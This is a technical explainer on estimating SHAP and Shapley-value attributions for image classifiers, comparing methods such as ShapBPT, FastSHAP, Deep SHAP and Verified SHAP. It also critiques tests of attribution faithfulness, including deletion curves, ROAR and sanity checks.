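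Splitting T once requires two new values of v, one for Q with T₁ added and one for Q with T₂ added. It leaves four smaller problems, because each half can come before or after the other. A balanced tree of depth d therefore requires a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2 = 2(4^d − 1)/3 values. Such a tree has 2^d regions, so the number of values grows only with the square of the number of regions. Rashid and colleagues give this growth as O(4^d) and call it exponential, which it is in the depth. Sixteen regions require 170 values and 256 regions require 43,690. Going down to all 50,176 pixels would still require about 1.7 billion.

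The Partition explainer in the SHAP package avoids most of this by splitting only some regions. It treats the image as a rectangle and cuts each region it splits in half across the longer side, regardless of what the picture shows. The user sets a limit on the number of classifier runs, and each split uses two. The pixels in any region left unsplit at the end share that region's score.

According to Rashid and colleagues, the explainer next splits the region with the highest total score. This concentrates the budget on the important parts of the image, but a region could stay whole if strong evidence for the class cancels strong evidence against it, because its total would be near zero. Their pseudocode instead orders regions by their weight in the recursion, which would split the image evenly.

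Each split doubles the number of sets Q that can precede a region, and we have to split the region again for each set. Following a single branch therefore takes 510 runs for eight splits and 1,022 for nine, so even a well-directed budget of 1,000 runs can isolate only one area of about 14 by 14 pixels. If an object lies across several rectangles, much of the budget goes to cutting around its edges.

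### ShapBPT

Rashid and colleagues keep the recursion and the budget but replace the rectangles with regions that follow the colours of the picture. Their tree, called a binary partition tree, grows from the bottom up. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² · area · √perimeter

All three quantities describe the merged region, and the squared colour range is summed over red, green and blue. Areas of even colour merge early, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. Building the tree doesn't require running the classifier. In a check on 100 photographs, dropping the colour term lowered the best overlap with the object by 24 percent, and dropping the perimeter term lowered it by 4 percent.

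#### The seven experiments

The experiments compared the method with SHAP's grid of rectangles and with LIME at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, and with several gradient methods where the model supported them.

| Images | Number | Model explained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 574 | ResNet-50 |
| the same photographs | 574 | an artificial linear model |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 621 | Swin vision transformer |
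| MS-COCO scenes | 274 | YOLO11s object detector |
| CelebA faces | 400 (elsewhere 106 or 436) | convolutional network for hair colour and glasses |
| MVTec hazelnuts | 280 | detector of defects |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | 593 | ViT-Base vision transformer |

The researchers measured each method's overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object, and how the output changed as they revealed or deleted pixels, starting with the highest-scoring. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT scored best on these measures, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs. On ResNet-50, however, SHAP's grid did slightly better than ShapBPT when revealing pixels and worse when deleting them, and Grad-CAM reached a similar overlap. On the Swin transformer, ShapBPT did best on every measure. The accompanying significance tests show only that the methods' averages are not all equal, not that ShapBPT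 is better than each of the others.

The artificial model gives the clearest evidence about efficiency. Its output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the exact scores are equal for all pixels in the object and zero elsewhere. Because the model has no interactions, both trees would reach these scores with an unlimited budget. ShapBPT did better than the grid at all three budgets, and in a further test with up to 2,000 runs, the grid needed a much larger budget to get similar results. The colour tree therefore finds outlined objects faster.

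For real networks, the two trees can have different exact scores, as with the three patches above. The experiments did not compare either tree's scores with the Shapley values. A method that cuts along the object's edge also gets a higher overlap score, even if the classifier relies on the background. The ResNet-50 experiment filled hidden regions with grey, which can leave a bird's outline visible.

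#### The user study

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning to rank four heat maps by how well they helped explain the classifier's prediction. Each student did this for images of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench, which gave 80 rankings in total. The students did not know which method had produced which map.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value against ShapBPT |
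|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| SHAP's grid | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

Only the lead over SHAP's grid is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers treat the 80 rankings as independent, although each student supplied four. They describe the study as small and preliminary. The students said they liked how clear and crisp ShapBPT's maps looked. Clarity does help people read a heat map, but the students could not know which map described the classifier correctly.

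### O-Shap

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also calculates Owen values over a tree, but uses the classifier's outputs to help build it. An edge detector first divides the image into small regions. The method then runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image set to an average value, and merges neighbouring regions that produce similar outputs. The tree typically has four or five levels, and a region can split into more than two parts.

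Zhou and colleagues want the tree to be consistent, meaning that if the classifier recognises the class in a small region, it also recognises it in any larger region containing it. Their proof that merging achieves this assumes that the output for a merged region is about the average of the outputs for its parts. A network may not satisfy this assumption. In the earlier example where both patches had a SHAP value of zero, each patch alone has a v of 0.6 with conditional removal, so the method would merge them. The merged region has a v of only 0.5, so if recognition requires 0.55, the classifier recognises the class in each patch but not in the merged region.

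They also argue that the null-player axiom does not suit convolutional networks, because a region may matter as a whole even though no single pixel in it ever changes the output. This is impossible, because if no pixel changed the output in any context, revealing the region one pixel at a time would not change it either.

On ImageNet-S50 photographs with a ResNet-50, O-Shap had the best average overlap with the objects, 0.34 compared with 0.28 for SHAP. On a measure based on bounding boxes, O-Shap scored 0.47 and SHAP scored 0.61. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per photograph, and SHAP took 3.7.

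Zhou and colleagues' timings do not show exponential growth, although they attribute the difference in speed to SHAP's exponential running time. When images grew from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, which is 64 times as many pixels, SHAP's time rose from 1.6 to 4.2 seconds, and O-Shap's rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3.2. The SHAP they timed must therefore have been an estimate with a limited number of runs, and the times depend largely on how many runs each method was allowed.

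Zhou and colleagues did not compare O-Shap with ShapBPT, and the two sets of experiments use different measures, so the results don't show which tree is better. ShapBPT's tree depends only on the photograph, so two networks explained on the same picture have the same groups if the budget is large enough. O-Shap's tree can change with the network, so a patch may score higher for one network than for another partly because it belongs to a different group.

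## Computing the scores from network layers or with a trained explainer

Sampling uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and it starts over for each image. Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP had to run a vision transformer more than 100,000 times per image before the patch scores stabilized. Several methods avoid most of these runs by using the network's layers or gradients, or by training a second network to predict the scores. A 2026 method calculates exact scores, but so far only for small networks.

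### Deep SHAP

A deep network is a chain of simple units, and for many of these we can write down the Shapley values directly. For weighted sums and activation functions with one input, the Shapley values equal DeepLIFT's scores. Max pooling, which outputs its largest input, is slightly harder. Suppose the inputs are 3, 2 and 0, each with a reference of 0. Either of the first two could raise the output to 2, so they share that amount equally, and the first input gets the remaining 1. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Lundberg and Lee give a procedure for max pooling that sorts the inputs first and whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially.

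Deep SHAP divides each input's Shapley value by the change in that input to get a multiplier. Like DeepLIFT, it then combines the multipliers along each route from a pixel to the output. For a single unit that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, 3 and 2, Deep SHAP gives the correct scores of 1 and 1, whereas DeepLIFT gave 0 and 2.

Exact scores for every unit do not guarantee exact scores for the network. Take f = max(x1 + x2, x2), with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. The max unit receives 2 and 1:

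| Input to the max unit | Value | Shapley value within the unit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The only route from x1 runs through the sum, so x1 scores 0.75. Two routes lead from x2, so it scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The true Shapley values are both 1, because either input alone gives an output of 1 and both together give 2.

The error arises because the max unit's Shapley values include a case in which its second input has risen to 1 while its first is still 0, which can't happen because x2 feeds into both. We can also write the same function as x2 + ReLU(x1). A network built that way has no max unit, and Deep SHAP gives it the correct scores. So two networks with identical outputs for every image can get different Deep SHAP scores.

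Lundberg and Lee use the average input as the reference. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) describes the version in the SHAP package as a modified DeepLIFT. This version averages the scores over a set of background images, which brings it closer to marginal removal, but the error from the chain rule remains. Lundberg and Lee's list of solvable units leaves out the softmax and the products inside attention layers, so vision transformers need further approximations.

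### Expected gradients

The Gradient explainer in the SHAP package uses expected gradients, a method that Gabriel Erion, Joseph Janizek and colleagues introduced in 2019. It extends Integrated Gradients from one baseline to many:

φ_i = E[(x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i], with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b)

Here b is a random background image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. For each sample, we blend our photograph with a background image, compute the gradient for the blend, and multiply it by the difference between the photograph and the background at each pixel. Each gradient covers all the pixels, so a few hundred samples can produce a full heat map. With enough samples, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output for the background images.

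Marginal SHAP values have the same total as expected gradients but divide it differently. To calculate them, we run the classifier on composite images, in which each patch comes entirely from either our photograph or the background image. Expected gradients use blended images, in which every pixel is a weighted average of the two.

Expected gradients and marginal SHAP values differ for f = x1² · x2 when both inputs are 1 and there are two equally likely background images, one with both inputs at 0 and one identical to ours. The identical image contributes nothing. For the other, the gradients at a blend with weight α on our image are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over both backgrounds gives expected gradients of 0.33 and 0.17. The marginal SHAP values are 0.25 each, because neither input raises the output from 0 without the other. The two methods agree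 when f is a sum of products and no feature appears more than once in the same product. Deep networks do not have this form.

Expected gradients are easier to use in one respect. A patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so redrawing the patches does not change the total for any region. With Shapley values, as we saw earlier, cutting patch A in half can change the value of patch B. But measuring what a patch adds to a partly visible picture still requires the collages, and taking more gradient samples will not make the expected gradients scores converge to the patches' Shapley values.

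### FastSHAP

Fast formulas exist for particular kinds of model, but *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that they need careful design and may require special modules or training. A trained explainer is a second network that takes in the photograph and outputs the scores, and it places fewer demands on the classifier.

The obvious way to train one is to show it thousands of photographs with their correct scores, which would be far too expensive to compute. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by using Kernel SHAP's regression as the training loss:

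E[(v(S) − v(nothing) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x, c))²]

The average is over random training images x, random classes c and random subsets S drawn according to the Shapley kernel. Each training step computes the explainer's scores, adds up those of the visible patches, and compares the sum with the actual change in v. A few subsets give little information about any one image, but the explainer uses the same weights for all images, so what it learns from one duck image helps it score the next.

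The scores must also add up to v(everything) − v(nothing). Jethani and colleagues prove that with this constraint, enough data and a flexible enough network, the best explainer outputs the exact Shapley values. Dividing any shortfall equally among the patches is one way to impose the constraint, and they prove that this step never moves the scores further from the exact Shapley values.

However, they left the step out for images. In the either-patch example, training without it would give A and B 0.2 each, because the kernel gives finite weights only to the subsets with one patch. The scores would then total 0.4 instead of 0.2, and subtracting half the excess from each would restore the correct 0.1. The distortion should be much smaller with 196 patches, because many of the sampled subsets are nearly complete and keep the total close to its correct value. For a perfectly trained explainer,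 omitting the step would shift all of an image's scores by the same amount, so their ranking would stay right, but a score near zero could have the wrong sign.

#### Speed and accuracy

On three tabular datasets, one pass through the explainer was as accurate as basic Kernel SHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 model runs. The best sampling method, which follows each random feature order with its reverse, needed 200 to 500 runs to match the explainer. On a fourth dataset, the explainer had a similar advantage under all three rules for removing features, so the approach does not depend on having a surrogate.

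For images, Jethani and colleagues used the two collections on which they had trained their surrogates, the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet photographs of Imagenette. The explainer was a ResNet-50 with its last layers replaced so that it output a grid of scores for each class. Nobody could compute the exact scores, so the researchers relied on the same hiding and revealing tests as in their comparison of surrogates with zeros. Agreement is how often a separate network still chose the classifier's original label. On Imagenette, the averages were:

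| Method | Agreement when hiding (lower is better) | Agreement when revealing (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Kernel SHAP with a surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.4 |

FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP with a surrogate estimate the same ranking of regions, so they would have had the same results if both were exact. Each had the better result on one of the tests, so at least one of them was still far from the correct ranking. Much of the error probably came from Kernel SHAP, which ran at the package's default settings and produced noisy maps.

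Training the surrogate and the explainer took 146 minutes, twice as long as training the surrogate alone. The explainer saves 35 seconds per photograph, so it makes up for its extra training time after about 125 photographs, or about 720 on CIFAR-10, where training took longer. Even with a quarter of the Imagenette training data, FastSHAP did better than most of the other methods.

### An explainer for vision transformers

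Covert and colleagues adapted this method to vision transformers in 2022. They started from the classifier they had fine-tuned on masked images and added one attention layer and three ordinary layers to output a score for every patch and class. This worked better than training from scratch, presumably because the network could already recognise the objects and only had to learn how much each patch contributed. They kept the step that corrects the total of the scores.

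They also proved a link between the training loss and the error in the scores. With M patches,

average error ≤ √(2H · (loss − lowest possible loss))

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), and the error for one image is the square root of the sum of its squared errors. For 196 patches, H is about 5.85, so an average error below 0.1 is certain once the loss is within 0.00085 of its minimum. The catch is that nobody knows the minimum. It is above zero whenever patches interact, since no additive explanation can then match v for every subset. Covert and colleagues therefore use the loss to choose between explainers, and do not use the bound to certify any of them.

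They trained explainers for Imagenette, the MURA collection of bone and joint X-rays, and photographs of pets in 37 classes. On two graphics cards, training took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 for the X-rays. The scores were about as accurate as those from 120,000 Kernel SHAP runs per image. This comparison measures the distance to the Shapley values themselves, so it is more direct evidence of accuracy than a test that hides patches.

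The explainer also did well when the researchers hid patches. As they removed the highest-scoring patches first, the average probability of the correct class on Imagenette was 0.69, compared with 0.78 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.95 for a random order. On X-rays classified as abnormal, it was 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the best other method. The explainer also had a clear advantage for classes other than the correct one, where its scores still tracked the effect of removing patches, while several other methods gave similar maps for every class.

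A trained explainer works for only one classifier and one removal rule, so changing either requires retraining. Its errors may also be larger for images unlike those it was trained on. With sampling, we can at least keep running the classifier until the scores stabilize.

### InstaSHAP and additive models

FastSHAP's explainer uses the whole photograph to score each patch. Enouen and Liu restrict it so that each patch's score, φ_i(x_i), depends only on that patch's content, and train it with the same kernel-weighted loss. The result, InstaSHAP, is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input. It can make predictions itself, and its terms serve as its SHAP values without further calculation. In tests on simulated data with ten features, it came closer to the true SHAP values than FastSHAP did.

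The restriction can be too tight even for a simple classifier. In the duck example, the classifier uses only the duck's head, but with conditional removal the head scores 0.24 beside water and 0.56 on dry land. A function of the head patch alone has to give the same score in both cases. Enouen and Liu also allow terms for pairs or larger groups of features, which count only when the whole group is visible. Dividing each term equally among its features then gives the Shapley values, and one pair term is enough to produce the correct scores in the duck example.

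Enouen and Liu also propose using additive models to check SHAP itself. If an additive model can match the original classifier's accuracy, we can generally trust SHAP values for that task, and if it cannot, we should be wary. They tried this on photographs of 200 species of birds, grouped into 37 families:

| Model | Correct species | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| one term per patch | 33.2% | 53.7% |
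| terms for 2 by 2 blocks of patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| terms for 3 by 3 blocks of patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

Larger blocks closed less than half of the gap, so the ResNet probably combines evidence from distant parts of the bird. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies what the network does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because SHAP fits new scores to every photograph, while the additive model has to use the same functions for all of them. Passing the check is not conclusive either, since an additive model can copy the duck classifier perfectly, yet the conditional SHAP values still give two fifths of the credit to the water.

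### Verified SHAP

None of these methods measures how far a particular score is from the exact value. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower and upper limits that provably contain the exact value, then narrows the gap until the two meet.

The method uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs. The simplest technique works layer by layer, computing limits on each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. If a neuron computes 2u − w, and u and w each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. To apply this to SHAP, Boetius and colleagues give each feature a switch that can take any value from 0 (filled in) to 1 (visible). Limits on the network's output that hold for all switch values also hold for every subset of features, because a subset sets each switch to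 0 or 1.

The limits are usually loose at first, so the method splits the subsets into those with and without a chosen feature and calculates new limits for each group. In the either-patch example, patch A adds between 0 and 0.2, so its score is in that range. After splitting on B, we find that A adds exactly 0.2 if B is hidden and exactly 0 if B is visible. Each group has half the Shapley weight, so A's score is 0.1.

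A group with r features fixed as visible and s features fixed in total has a weight of 1/[(s + 1) · C(s, r)], however many subsets it contains. The method next splits the groups that contribute most to the remaining gap. A group needs no more splitting once its upper and lower limits are equal. For a linear model this happens immediately, but in the worst case the method has to separate every subset.

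#### Sizes within reach

Boetius and colleagues explained a convolutional network's score for "4" on an image of a handwritten 2. They divided the image into an 8 by 8 grid and replaced missing cells with zeros. The 64 cells form more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but their method found the exact importance scores in 34 seconds. A recognisable pattern appeared after 25 seconds.

This was possible because v had the same value for many of the subsets. Blank cells probably explain much of that, since filling a black cell with black changes nothing. A colour photograph has few such cells, and classifiers for photographs are far larger than this digit network, so the result does not show that the same computation is feasible for 64 patches of a photograph.

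The difficulty varies widely between tables of data. With marginal removal and 100 background rows, the method found exact scores for up to 25 features, while a standard program that tries every subset ran out of memory above 20. For a table of sonar readings with 60 features, the method took 13 seconds to bring every score to within 10 percent of the network's output, but it failed to find tight limits for three other tables with 28, 56 and 58 features. Most of these networks had only one to three small hidden layers.

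#### What exact scores reveal about sampling

With exact scores, one can measure sampling error directly. Boetius and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 100 times at each sample size on networks with 22, 23 and 25 features, and recorded the largest error in any score. Kernel SHAP was less accurate than Verified SHAP even with the largest samples that fitted in 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. That memory limit may be due more to the software than to sampling itself, because one can process subsets in batches.

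A single Kernel SHAP run was much faster, but it doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating the largest runs 100 times to see how much the scores varied took 346, 123 and 351 seconds for the three tables. Verified SHAP typically found the exact scores for the same tables in 25, 133 and 316 seconds.

In a separate comparison, Leverage SHAP had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP, as it had in Musco and Witter's tests on decision trees. TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to the sampled values, did well on some networks and poorly on others. Earlier tests on tree-based models had not made this variability obvious, so an estimator's accuracy on those models is a poor guide to its accuracy on neural networks.

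### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main options for photographs and includes Verified SHAP's result for digits. The times come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Training | Time per image | Removal rule | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with a surrogate | 73 minutes | 35 seconds | conditional | too few subsets, imperfect surrogate |
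| Deep SHAP | none | 0.4 seconds | baseline or marginal | chain rule between layers |
| Expected gradients | none | one gradient per sample | blends with background images | a different division of the total |
| FastSHAP | 146 minutes | 0.002 seconds | any, usually conditional | imperfect explainer and surrogate |
| Vision-transformer explainer | 19 to 60 hours, plus fine-tuning | one pass | conditional | imperfect explainer and surrogate |
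| InstaSHAP | an additive model | one pass | conditional | interactions the model leaves out |
| Verified SHAP | none | 34 seconds for a 64-cell digit | baseline or marginal | none once the limits meet |

Sampling error is the easiest of these to notice, because a second run gives different scores. Deep SHAP and the trained explainers give the same scores every time, even when the scores are wrong. Before relying on a trained explainer, it makes sense to compare its scores on a few photographs with those from a very long sampling run that uses the same surrogate. Deep SHAP needs a similar check against sampling with the same background images.

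## Tests of whether the scores are accurate and useful

The software that produces a SHAP heat map may miscalculate the Shapley values, or the values may misrepresent the classifier, for instance because grey patches distort its output. Even a correct map may not help anyone. We can check for miscalculation by comparing estimates with exact values, as Musco and Witter did for decision trees and Boetius and colleagues did for small networks. Tests of whether a map reflects the classifier are mostly indirect, because nobody knows for certain what a large network relies on.

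### SHAP's original tests

Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assign credit in two invented cases. Thirty people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with a fever and a cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with neither. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0 and had together earned one dollar for each point of the highest score.

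| Case | Each one alone | Each one removed from the rest | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough, total 2 | 5, 5 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Three men, total $5 | 5, 4, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |

People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The sickness case is a weak test, because any rule that divides the whole total and treats the two symptoms alike gives each symptom 1. The case of the three men is a stronger test, because other divisions, such as giving the whole $5 to the top scorer, also add up to the right total. People's agreement on $3, $2 and $0 is some evidence that they find Shapley's division fair.

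However, the participants in the user studies knew the exact rule behind each total and could easily see what would happen if one man had not taken part. With a deep network and a photograph, we know neither the rule nor what a missing patch should look like. The studies therefore support the averaging rule, but they are not evidence that any method of filling in missing pixels is right or that a heat map accurately describes a network.

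Lundberg and Lee also tested a convolutional network on handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose which 20 percent of the pixels (about 157 of 784) to remove from an image of an 8 to turn it into a 3. Over 20 random images, methods closer to the Shapley values shifted the log-odds further towards "3". Twenty images is a small sample, and digits suit this test unusually well. An 8 with part of its outline erased looks like a 3, which is a familiar input for the network, whereas a photograph with a fifth of its pixels blacked out looks unlike ordinary photographs.

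### Deletion and insertion curves

The digit test measures one point on a deletion curve. To draw the whole curve, we remove the features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot the classifier's output after each step. An insertion curve starts with everything hidden and reveals the features in the same order. With a good ranking, the output falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion, so the area under each curve summarizes how good the ranking is. The hiding and revealing tests of FastSHAP and the vision-transformer explainer were deletion and insertion tests.

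The curves depend only on the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 0.1 to each would not change the curves. We therefore cannot use the curves to check whether the scores add up to the right total. That property is the main reason to choose Shapley values over simpler scores.

An explanation method can also directly optimise the curve of classifier output as image regions are revealed. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on a greedy search that repeatedly reveals whichever region raises the output most. With 64 regions, the search takes 2,080 runs of the classifier. They describe Shapley-style methods as only moderately faithful, but they measure faithfulness by the same kind of curve that the search optimises.

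In the either-patch example with 98 irrelevant patches, the search reveals A first, and the expected output rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Revealing B then adds nothing, so B ties with the irrelevant patches and the search may put it last. The search still produces a perfect insertion curve, and so does SHAP, which ranks both A and B above the rest. Only a deletion curve would show the difference between the two rankings, because the output stays at 0.9 until both A and B are removed. Gu and colleagues allow for a search that also scores the drop in output when regions are removed, but their main experiments scored only the output for the revealed regions.

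#### Judging scores with the filling that produced them

A deletion test must replace the pixels it deletes, so it needs a removal rule too. With a black baseline, the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 gets no credit because it is already black. A deletion test that blacks out pixels cannot detect this mistake, because it also leaves the gap unchanged. It even gives a worse score to a method that correctly ranks the gap first, since the first few deletions then have no effect.

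Covert and colleagues compared Shapley values from three removal rules on 100 handwritten digits. They explained the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, so if a ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked features first makes the loss rise quickly. The table shows the average loss for each rule, where higher is better.

| What the test puts in the holes | Scores from zeros | Scores from marginal removal | Scores from a surrogate |
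|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 10.3 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| a surrogate's estimate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| a new network's estimate, after training on masked digits | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

When the test replaces the removed pixels with zeros, the scores computed with zeros do much better. When it uses a surrogate, the order is reversed. The new network in the last row is not clearly a neutral test, even though it produced none of the scores. Covert and colleagues point out that it also approximates conditional removal, and that it measures how much information the pixels contain rather than how the original network uses them.

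We can still compare ways of summarising the effects by keeping the removal rule fixed. When the surrogate was used for both the scores and the test, Shapley values reached 3.15, compared with 1.06 for patch-only scores, 0.86 for Banzhaf values and 0.43 for removal scores. Covert and colleagues think Shapley values did well because a deletion curve, like the Shapley formula, includes subsets of every size. If so, this test also favours Shapley values because it resembles the way they are calculated.

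The digits were part of a larger comparison of 80 methods, 68 of them new. Covert and colleagues used 30 of the methods to explain a model that predicted from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With so few features, they could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets and use the resulting scores as a reference. Across 256 people, scores from a surrogate were closest to the reference on average, though a few were far off. Scores from fixed values or uniform random draws were usually the furthest away. This is more direct evidence for surrogates than the deletion curves, but it covers only conditional scores and a small table of data.

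#### Painting in a different object

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* tries to avoid leaving unrealistic holes in the test images. Suppose a classifier's top label for a photograph is "duck" and its second choice is "goose". The test cuts out the highest-scoring 10 to 50 percent of the patches and uses Stable Diffusion to paint a goose in the gap. The result counts in the heat map's favor only if "goose" becomes the top label. The usual versions of the test count any change of label, even a change to "jigsaw puzzle".

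The credit also depends on where the evidence for "goose" is in the new picture. The test makes a second heat map, for "goose", and calculates what share of its highest-scoring pixels are in the repainted area or had high scores for "goose" in the original photograph.

To see whether a test can recognise a useless explanation, the researchers included random heat maps. They put each test's results on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average result for real methods and the result for random maps:

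| What the test puts in the holes | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (deleted pixels) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| a painted alternative | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, blur and average colour separated real from random maps about as well as painting did. The methods tested on convolutional networks included Gradient SHAP, a version of expected gradients. The older tests gave the top rank to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while the new test gave it to Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. In a user study, 22 people gave 656 judgments on images where the tests ranked different maps first, and they overwhelmingly chose the new test's top-ranked map.

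The new test uses Stable Diffusion to fill holes in an image with a goose. SHAP does not normally fill holes this way, so the test removes the advantage a method gets from using the same filling as the test. But the test has its own biases. It uses a method's own maps to help grade that method, and it probably favours compact maps, which leave one large hole for the goose, over scattered maps, which leave many small ones. The researchers think scattered maps had an unfair advantage in the older tests because they produce strange pictures, but the small holes could also explain part of SmoothGrad's fall. The user study measured which maps looked convincing, not which were correct.

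### Retraining after removal

In a deletion test, a classifier can fail because the altered pictures are unfamiliar, not just because they have lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of each ImageNet photograph's pixels with the average colour. The original ResNet-50 classified only 0.5 percent of the altered photographs correctly. New networks trained on altered photographs classified 63.5 percent correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for intact photographs. Most of the original network's errors therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered pictures.

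Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes each image's highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test sets, trains new networks from scratch and measures how far their accuracy falls. They used three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

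Hooker and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR with Deep SHAP on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps, and reports that smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought them up to a similar level.

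*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise found that ROAR consistently gives better scores to blurry maps. One likely reason is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing region. Deep SHAP's result may therefore be partly due to the texture of its maps, so it is weak evidence that the method picked the wrong parts of the picture.

ROAR also measures something different from SHAP. If we remove the head from every image in the duck example, a new network can still be right 90 percent of the time by using the water, which the original network ignored. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which applied ROAR to Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, similarly notes that ROAR shows which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to any one prediction.

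The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map traces the duck exactly, each duck photograph is left with a duck-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the precise map scores poorly on the test.

### Overlap with object outlines

Another common test compares the heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The usual measure is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If the map highlights 300 pixels, the object covers 500 and they share 200, the overlap is 200/600, or 0.33. ShapBPT and O-Shap beat SHAP's standard image explainer on measures of this kind.

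The overlap between a map and the object measures the map's accuracy only if we already know that the network relies on the whole object and nothing else. We know this about the artificial model in the ShapBPT experiments, but rarely about a real network. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, an accurate map has an overlap near zero, while a map that wrongly highlights the duck could score close to 1. Hase and Shen, who reviewed 70 papers on interpreting models, warn that comparing explanations with human ones tests their plausibility rather than their faithfulness, and may reward deceptive methods.

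### Networks with random weights

A map that looks the same for a trained network and a useless one does not show what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

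Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, which randomizes a network's layers. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when the ranking took the scores' signs into account, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking at the maps could easily miss.

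*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a SHAP version of DeepLIFT passed a sanity check because its maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) introduced a faster Shapley method for images and reported that the method's maps, and those of every method it was compared with, degraded completely for a random network. That test used a small network and artificial images.

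These passes are unsurprising, because exact SHAP scores add up to f(x) − v(nothing) and so must change when that difference does. But the map may still look similar. With a black baseline, only the strokes of a handwritten digit can have colour, so a map of a random network could still look like a 4. Similarly, a tree of regions that follows the picture's colours will produce crisp outlines even if the network has learned nothing.

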